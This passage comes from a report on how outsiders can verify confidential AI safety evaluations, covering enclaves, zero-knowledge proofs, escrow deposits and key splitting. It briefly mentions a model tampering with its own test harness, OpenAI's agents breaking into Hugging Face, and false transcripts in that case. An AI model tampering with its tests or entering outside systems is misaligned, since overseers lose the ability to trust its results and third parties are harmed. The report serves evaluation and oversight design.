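3. Each asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, they can exchange dummy versions of the model or the test to practise on.
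5. Each uploads its secret files and its code, and may hide parts of the code.
6. Each reviews the visible parts of the other's code, along with an attestation about the hidden parts, and decides whether to approve it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever of them they agreed should receive it.

The attestation in step 6 addresses the problem that both programs may contain trade secrets, but it would be reckless to approve code that could secretly send data elsewhere. Trask and colleagues propose restricting the hidden parts to an agreed list of basic functions. Adding two tables of numbers is allowed, for example, but opening a network connection is not. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code can't send out its questions, even without knowing what the code calculates.

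This restriction is better at preventing leaks than at preventing manipulation. Code that uses only permitted arithmetic could still steer the model towards safer answers whenever a question looked like part of a test. There is no evidence that Google did anything like this, but the list of permitted functions alone wouldn't rule it out.

The model ran on a single NVIDIA H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, in a Google Cloud machine whose Intel processor encrypted the main memory. The MLCommons questions covered topics such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the answers. The enclave could provide evidence of how the machine produced the answers, but the grading still depended on AVERI's judgement.

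### Where AVERI still had to trust Google

Trask and colleagues disclose that the pilot fell short of the full design in several ways. Running Gemini using only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some of Google's own functions remained and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it, but it had to take Google's word that nothing would leak from that part of the code.

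AVERI couldn't fully check the operating system either. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated how it builds the system. But each build uses private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce exactly the same file.

Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. This matters more than in most uses of an enclave, because Google owned both the model and the cloud, and wasn't supposed to see the questions. That weakens the usual argument that a cloud company has little reason to collude with a chip manufacturer to spy on a customer. A neutral cloud company and a separate verifier would protect an evaluator better, though Google would then have to send its encrypted weights to another company's data centre.

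The pilot also used a model that was fairly easy to test this way. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google described Flash-Lite as the fastest and cheapest model in its family, and it had been generally available for more than a year. It fitted on one GPU, but the largest models are too big for that. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 of the same GPUs just to hold its weights. Trask and colleagues name encrypted groups of many GPUs as their next milestone.

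Computing overhead may be a smaller obstacle than it was for the Cambridge prototype. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at less than 5%, but they cite NVIDIA's 2023 measurements and report no measurements from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. Much of that work should get easier with practice, although a developer that changes its code for every model will need a new review each time.

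Google and its partners published no score. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, so the public learned that the method can work but not how safe the model is. AVERI took no payment for the pilot, according to MINT Research, though it accepts free API use from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

The method could be especially useful for second examinations. An evaluator that doesn't want to show its questions to a rival could put them in an enclave, where the rival could rerun the test on the same checkpoint without reading them. An enclave could also run an evaluator's code on a model's internal workings and return only a summary, which would allow deeper tests without the developer handing over the weights. The developer would have to limit the summary's length, because a long enough output could be used to leak the weights.

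Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could stop a model from tampering with its own test, since changing the harness would change the hash and halt the run. That would be valuable after the incident at OpenAI, but the measurements described above would not be enough. The enclave measures software when loading it, so it might miss a change made in memory afterwards. It would have to keep checking while the test ran.

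### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the secret data behind it. For an AI test, the developer would first commit cryptographically to the model's weights, then run the model on the questions and publish a proof that the answers came from those weights. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip manufacturer.

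The developer has to run the calculation itself, so it needs to see the questions. This kind of proof would therefore protect the model but not the test, whereas an enclave can protect both.

Speed is the other obstacle. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues described proofs of this kind as "orders of magnitude slower" than their enclave. That is a rough comparison, not an estimate for any particular large model. If proving a calculation took 100 times as long as running it, the proof for a 10-hour test would take about six weeks. At 1,000 times, it would take more than a year. Both are longer than the usual testing window.

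Spot checks could reduce the work of proving. Suppose a developer commits to the weights and to 1,000 answers, including the random numbers that the software used to choose each word. The evaluator then picks 20 answers at random, and the developer proves only those. If 100 of the answers were fake, the sample would include at least one of them about 88% of the time, with a fiftieth of the work of proving everything. The developer must commit before it learns which answers the evaluator will pick. A spot check is much worse at catching rare fraud. If only one answer were fake, the sample would include it 2% of the time.

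### What a valid proof leaves open

An attestation can cover the weights used in the test, but the company may serve different ones to the public. Schnabl and colleagues propose that the company also serve the model from an enclave, which would refuse to load weights that didn't match the tested fingerprint and would attach an attestation to every reply. Hidden instructions and filters would need the same checks.

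The Gemini pilot did not prove that the model in the enclave was the one behind Google's public API. Trask and colleagues give no fingerprint of the weights, and a fingerprint would have been little use unless Google also attested what its public API was running. An easier check would be to compare the enclave's answers with the public API's statistically, though this could miss the substitution of a slightly different model.

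An enclave can't show whether a test measures the right thing. It could have proved that GPT-5.6 Sol produced a certain set of transcripts and that METR's program calculated the time horizon correctly, but it would have confirmed all three of METR's conflicting estimates equally well.

In PySyft, the participants decide who receives the result, so it may never be published. The Cambridge design sends it straight to a public log, but a developer could first run the same test privately and run it publicly only if it liked the score. It could also repeat the public test and advertise the best result. To make such selective reporting harder, the evaluator could log a commitment to the test before each run, with a date by which the result is due. Readers could then see if a result was missing. A rule that only logged tests count as evidence would give developers a reason to use the log, though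 it couldn't stop them from running the test privately first.

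## Depositing test materials so that they can be checked later

A commitment can prove that a file hasn't changed, but only if someone still has the file and is willing to open it. Escrow can arrange both in advance. One party deposits materials with a neutral holder, who releases them only under agreed conditions. For a confidential evaluation, the deposit could include the transcripts, the test software and even the model's weights. As of December 2026, nobody appears to run such a scheme for frontier models, although several people have proposed parts of one.

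### The proposals

The most explicit proposal is in *Safety cases we can check together*, a forum post whose author helped set up Taiwan's AI Evaluation Center in 2023. A developer would publish a fingerprint of every version it serves, record its complete safety tests inside a secure enclave, and put an identical copy of the served model in escrow. The copy would become public on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models were already ahead on every risk the developer tracks. Releasing the old model would then add little danger, and anyone could check it against the fingerprint and test transcripts. The proposal doesn't specify who would hold the copy or who would decide that public models have caught up.

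*Proof of retention*, another forum post, argues against making a second copy. The developer would keep the weights itself and regularly post a short mathematical proof that it still has the file whose fingerprint it registered. Storage would cost about $10,000 over 30 years. A developer could register and keep a file of zeros instead, so an auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file is the real model. The proof also doesn't give anyone the right to run the model. After the Hugging Face incident, such a proof could have shown METR that OpenAI still had the encrypted main model, but METR couldn't have tested it.

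The fullest design comes from *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026). NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference. Researchers who claim in a paper that a model is safe enough would publish their evidence or, if that would be dangerous, show it to a confidential panel of five to seven experts. In an invented example, the panel receives all the prompts, the scoring instructions, the score for each prompt, the checkpoint's fingerprint, and instructions for accessing the checkpoint. Researchers who couldn't show their evidence even to a panel could mention the result but not use it to justify a release. However, the panel would check the evidence around the time of publication, and its confidentiality agreements would end when the researchers' paper was published or rejected, so a finding disputed three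 years later would need a longer arrangement.

Two other proposals are more modest. *AI model registries* calls for a government-run register of evaluation methods and results, but not model weights. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (Ku and Siddiqui, 2026) proposes a "preservation package" for organisations that let AI models make consequential decisions, so that a reviewer still has evidence after the model is gone.

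### What to deposit

Transcripts are the most useful item for their size. Siddiqui asked four models to approve or decline the same 50 cases and published all the answers. Ku later recalculated the results from those files and got the same figures. The two also corrected a mistake in the original description, which had treated models of different sizes from the same family as predecessor and successor. They then compared each older model's answers with those of the replacement its host recommends, without sending any new queries. One replacement decided 19 of the 50 cases differently from the model it replaced, though different settings may explain part of the difference.

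The terms of access can prevent outsiders from checking results even when the check doesn't require querying a model. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) comes with a program that regenerates every test item and recalculates the results from saved answers. The program works from public files for only four of the seven models, because the terms for the other three don't allow their answers to be published. A confidential deposit could allow the results for those three to be checked, if the terms let the tester give the answers to whoever holds the deposit.

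Transcripts can't show what a model would have done with another prompt. Sarkar notes that Johnson and Obradovich could no longer resubmit the prompts from their published study after OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, though their data and code survived. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), which presents a collection of AI-written texts, describes a sensible policy of archiving open models in full and collecting samples from closed ones while they are available. The collection missed the original GPT-3, which the paper calls "probably lost forever".

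A deposit needs to include the model's weights only for claims that transcripts can't settle, such as a finding that a model shows no sign of deception. It should then also include the software that runs the weights, the model's hidden instructions and its filters.

The deposit also needs a fingerprint of the model, taken on the day of the test. None of the nine providers surveyed by Abraham and Bucknall lets outsiders trace a served model back to the version in its safety report, so without a fingerprint, a later examiner using the deposit could test the wrong version.

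The harness is the item most likely to turn out to be outdated or incomplete. Businesses have long used escrow for source code, the human-readable form of a program. A customer who depends on a supplier's software pays a third party to hold the code in case the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining it. When the customer opens the deposit, it may contain an old version, or lack a library, a password or the instructions for building the program. Escrow companies therefore offer to test deposits, from checking the list of files to building and running the software.

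An evaluator should have someone who didn't write the test harness set it up on an empty computer, using only the deposit, and try to reproduce a known score with an open-weight model. If an AI model grades the answers, it should preferably be open-weight too, because a provider may withdraw a closed one. If the grader is closed, the evaluator should deposit its saved grades.

### Who holds it

Leaving everything with the developer is cheap and creates no new copies, but an examiner then needs the developer's cooperation when a finding is in dispute. A government body is more independent, though the American testing centre would struggle to do this today. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the centre's budget at $15 million and considers that too small for assessing models systematically. The Next Web reports that the centre has fewer than 200 staff and no statutory authority, so it couldn't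 require a deposit.

Vishwarupe and colleagues prefer a network of hosts, including government institutes, independent evaluators and universities. No single budget cut or change of government could then end the scheme, and a biology claim could go to a host that understands biology. In their proposal, the conference would assign the host, because developers might otherwise look for the most lenient one. They suggest METR as a possible host, but it would be a poor choice for disputes about its own evaluations.

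Several holders can also share control of one encrypted file. *Constrained Policy Optimization for Provably Fair Order Matching* (2026) describes this for a financial trading system. The model's weights stay encrypted, and each member of a committee holds part of the key. If someone challenges a result, the committee reruns the model and jointly signs its verdict. A committee rerunning a language model would have to allow for chance variation between runs.

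The usual way to split a key treats it as a secret number s. To let any three of five holders recover it, a program picks two random numbers, a and b, and gives holder number x the value

f(x) = s + ax + bx²

Any three values determine the whole curve, including its starting point, s. If s is 42, a is 3 and b is 2, the first three holders receive 47, 56 and 69. Together they can calculate s as 3 × 47 − 3 × 56 + 69 = 42. Real systems use very large numbers and a special arithmetic, so that two holders can learn nothing about the key from their shares.

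Suppose that over ten years each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing its share of the key and a 5% chance of letting a thief copy it. If a single holder kept the whole key, it would have a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of being stolen. If any three of five shares are enough to recover the key, both chances fall to about 0.1%. Requiring all five would make theft even less likely but raise the chance of losing the key to 23%. These figures are too optimistic if the holders use the same security software, since one flaw could expose several shares.

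### What opens the deposit

A date is the simplest trigger for opening a deposit because the holder can check it without anyone's help. Tying access to the model's release is riskier, since a developer that shelves the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, would keep the deposit closed for good. The model's retirement is a natural time to open transcripts, because outsiders can no longer test the public model and its secrets are worth less. In Siddiqui's count of 22 retirements at three providers, the median model life was about 16 months, so the wait would often be bearable, but a fixed date should still serve as a backstop.

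An incident is a better reason to open a deposit early, but it is harder to define. Under a New York law, as published by the State Senate, theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a trigger with the same condition would have left the deposit closed. An escrow agreement could use a lower threshold, such as any unauthorised access to an outside organisation's computers.

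Courts and regulators can sometimes demand the records anyway, and a deposit makes it more likely that the records still exist. For other release triggers, the agreement has to specify what happens if the developer objects. In software escrow, the supplier can often contest a release, and the customer may then have to wait for an arbitrator. The holder should therefore open the deposit after a fixed period unless someone with authority over the dispute orders it not to.

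### Who may look, and what they may publish

Medicine has more experience with this problem. In 2009, the drug company Roche promised full reports of its trials of the flu drug Tamiflu to researchers working with Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence. The researchers didn't get all of them until 2013. By the time their review was published in 2014, governments had been stockpiling the drug for years. The review found that Tamiflu shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day, and found no good evidence that it kept people out of hospital.

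Access can also be too awkward to be much use. When independent researchers reanalysed a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in teenagers, GlaxoSmithKline let them read about 77,000 pages of patient records, but only on screen through a remote system. They needed about 1,000 hours to check a third of the records. In 2015 they still overturned the original conclusion, finding that the drug didn't work for these patients and caused harm.

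An escrow agreement should set a deadline for access and let examiners search, count and rescore the files with their own programs inside the holder's system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes outside auditors with deep, secure access to companies' non-public information, and they would be obvious candidates for examiners. Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude reviewers who had, in the previous five years, written papers with the people they were checking, and would log everyone's access.

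The examiner should be free to publish at least the verdict, any corrected score and a list of what the deposit lacked. Vishwarupe and colleagues want a public statement of 200 to 500 words that covers the caveats without revealing the evidence. The developer could check a draft for secrets, but a veto over the verdict would defeat the purpose of the deposit.

### What developers already have to keep

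Existing laws mostly require developers to keep documents, which is much less than an examiner would want. Ku and Siddiqui point out that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and automatic logs for at least six months, but doesn't require them to keep the model itself usable.

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model's release, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also give the office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks. Five samples can show what a test looked like but will often miss faults. If 7% of the transcripts were false, as in the Hugging Face case, five random ones would include a false one only about 30% of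 the time.

New York came closer to a deposit rule. Under the RAISE Act as passed in 2025, developers would have had to keep information on specific tests and their results for as long as a model was deployed plus five years, in enough detail for others to repeat the testing procedure, according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Legislators have since brought the act closer to California's law, so the earlier wording is more useful as an example of what a rule could require than as a description of developers' current duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the duty to justify redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years now matches California's. Developers must also send the state a summary of their risk assessments for internally used models every three months, according to Davis Polk,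 another law firm, which could create a record of models that are never released to the public.

These duties fall on developers. An outside evaluator's contract may instead require it to destroy data, which Hurel and colleagues recommend as a protection against model theft. An evaluator that deletes its transcripts when the work ends has nothing left to deposit, so the parties need to agree on the deposit before testing starts.

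### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator tests an unreleased trillion-parameter model in March 2027. It runs the model six times on each of 200 hacking tasks, and the model succeeds in 216 of the 1,200 runs, or 18%. The transcripts average a million tokens, at about four bytes per token. The developer, the evaluator, a government institute, a university and an escrow company each hold part of the key to the encrypted weights, and any three of them together can open the file.

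| Item | Size | Holder | What opens it | Check it allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints of everything below | A few kilobytes | A public log | Nothing, since they are public from the start | Shows that the deposit hasn't changed |
| Unredacted report | 10 megabytes | Escrow company | March 2029, or a regulator's order | Guides a re-analysis |
| Transcripts, scores and scoring code | 5 gigabytes | Escrow company and university | A formal dispute, an incident, or the model's retirement; March 2029 at the latest | Re-analysis |
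| Questions and harness, with a simulated network for each task | 400 gigabytes | Escrow company | The same | Replication on the released model; an exact rerun if the weights are also available |
| Encrypted weights and the software to run them | 1.1 terabytes | Escrow company, with the key split among all five | Three key-holders agree that a re-analysis can't settle the dispute | Exact rerun, with the harness |

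In 2028, a critic suspects that the tools in the harness often crashed. A second examiner reads the transcripts and finds 300 failed runs in which a crash stopped the model. Excluding those runs raises the success rate to 24%. But with working tools, the model might have failed all 300 or succeeded in all of them, so the examiner can conclude from the transcripts only that its success rate would have been between 18% and 43%.

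To narrow that range, the examiner could repair the tools and repeat the 300 runs on the stored weights. This would be a corrected test rather than an exact rerun. Without the weights, the examiner would have to use the released model, and any difference in the results might be due to later training.

Storing all this would be cheap, since *Proof of retention* estimates that several terabytes cost a few hundred dollars a year. Using it would cost more. Renting 16 graphics processors for two weeks would cost about $16,000, assuming $3 an hour for each. Reading the transcripts could cost even more, since METR received about $400,000 in API credits to analyse a similar number at OpenAI. The agreement should specify who pays, or the deposit may go unused for lack of money.

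### Theft, leaks and fewer tests

The strongest argument against depositing weights is that each additional copy could be stolen. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft as high when outsiders can read the weights. Splitting the key protects the stored file, but someone still has to decrypt it for a rerun, preferably inside an enclave. While a model is still commercially valuable, it would be safer for the developer to keep the weights, prove regularly that it still has them, and be bound by contract to allow reruns. The developer could give the escrow company an encrypted copy when it retires the model. Transcripts carry less of this risk, though those from biology or hacking tests also need careful handling.

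Test questions can also leak. Hurel and colleagues rate accidental exposure as a high risk for both evaluation data and weights. As *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains, the developer and the evaluator can both have information to protect, so neither should receive the other's part of the deposit when it is opened. The evaluator could also randomly split its questions in half and let the examiner open only one half. That would be enough to expose a badly designed test, and the evaluator could keep using the other half.

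Even if the deposit was complete, the harness will eventually stop running, because chips change and a simulated network may depend on an outside service that no longer exists. The holder could run the harness once a year with the open-weight model and ask the evaluator to repair it while its authors still remember how it works. After ten years, re-analysing the transcripts may be the only check still possible, because text files will probably outlast the software. This is another reason to deposit the transcripts even when the weights are safe.

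The hardest problem is that developers may test less if others can later open the records. In reply to a similar worry, Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a company's refusal to show evidence even in confidence is informative about its claim. That reply works when a company wants credit for a finding, but not when it quietly decides not to run a test. A deposit rule that applied only to completed tests would put careful developers at a disadvantage. A law could avoid this by requiring certain tests as well as the deposit, and by limiting how regulators may use honest mistakes they find in the records. Where testing is voluntary, evaluators would do better to start with transcripts and scoring code, which developers have less reason to refuse.
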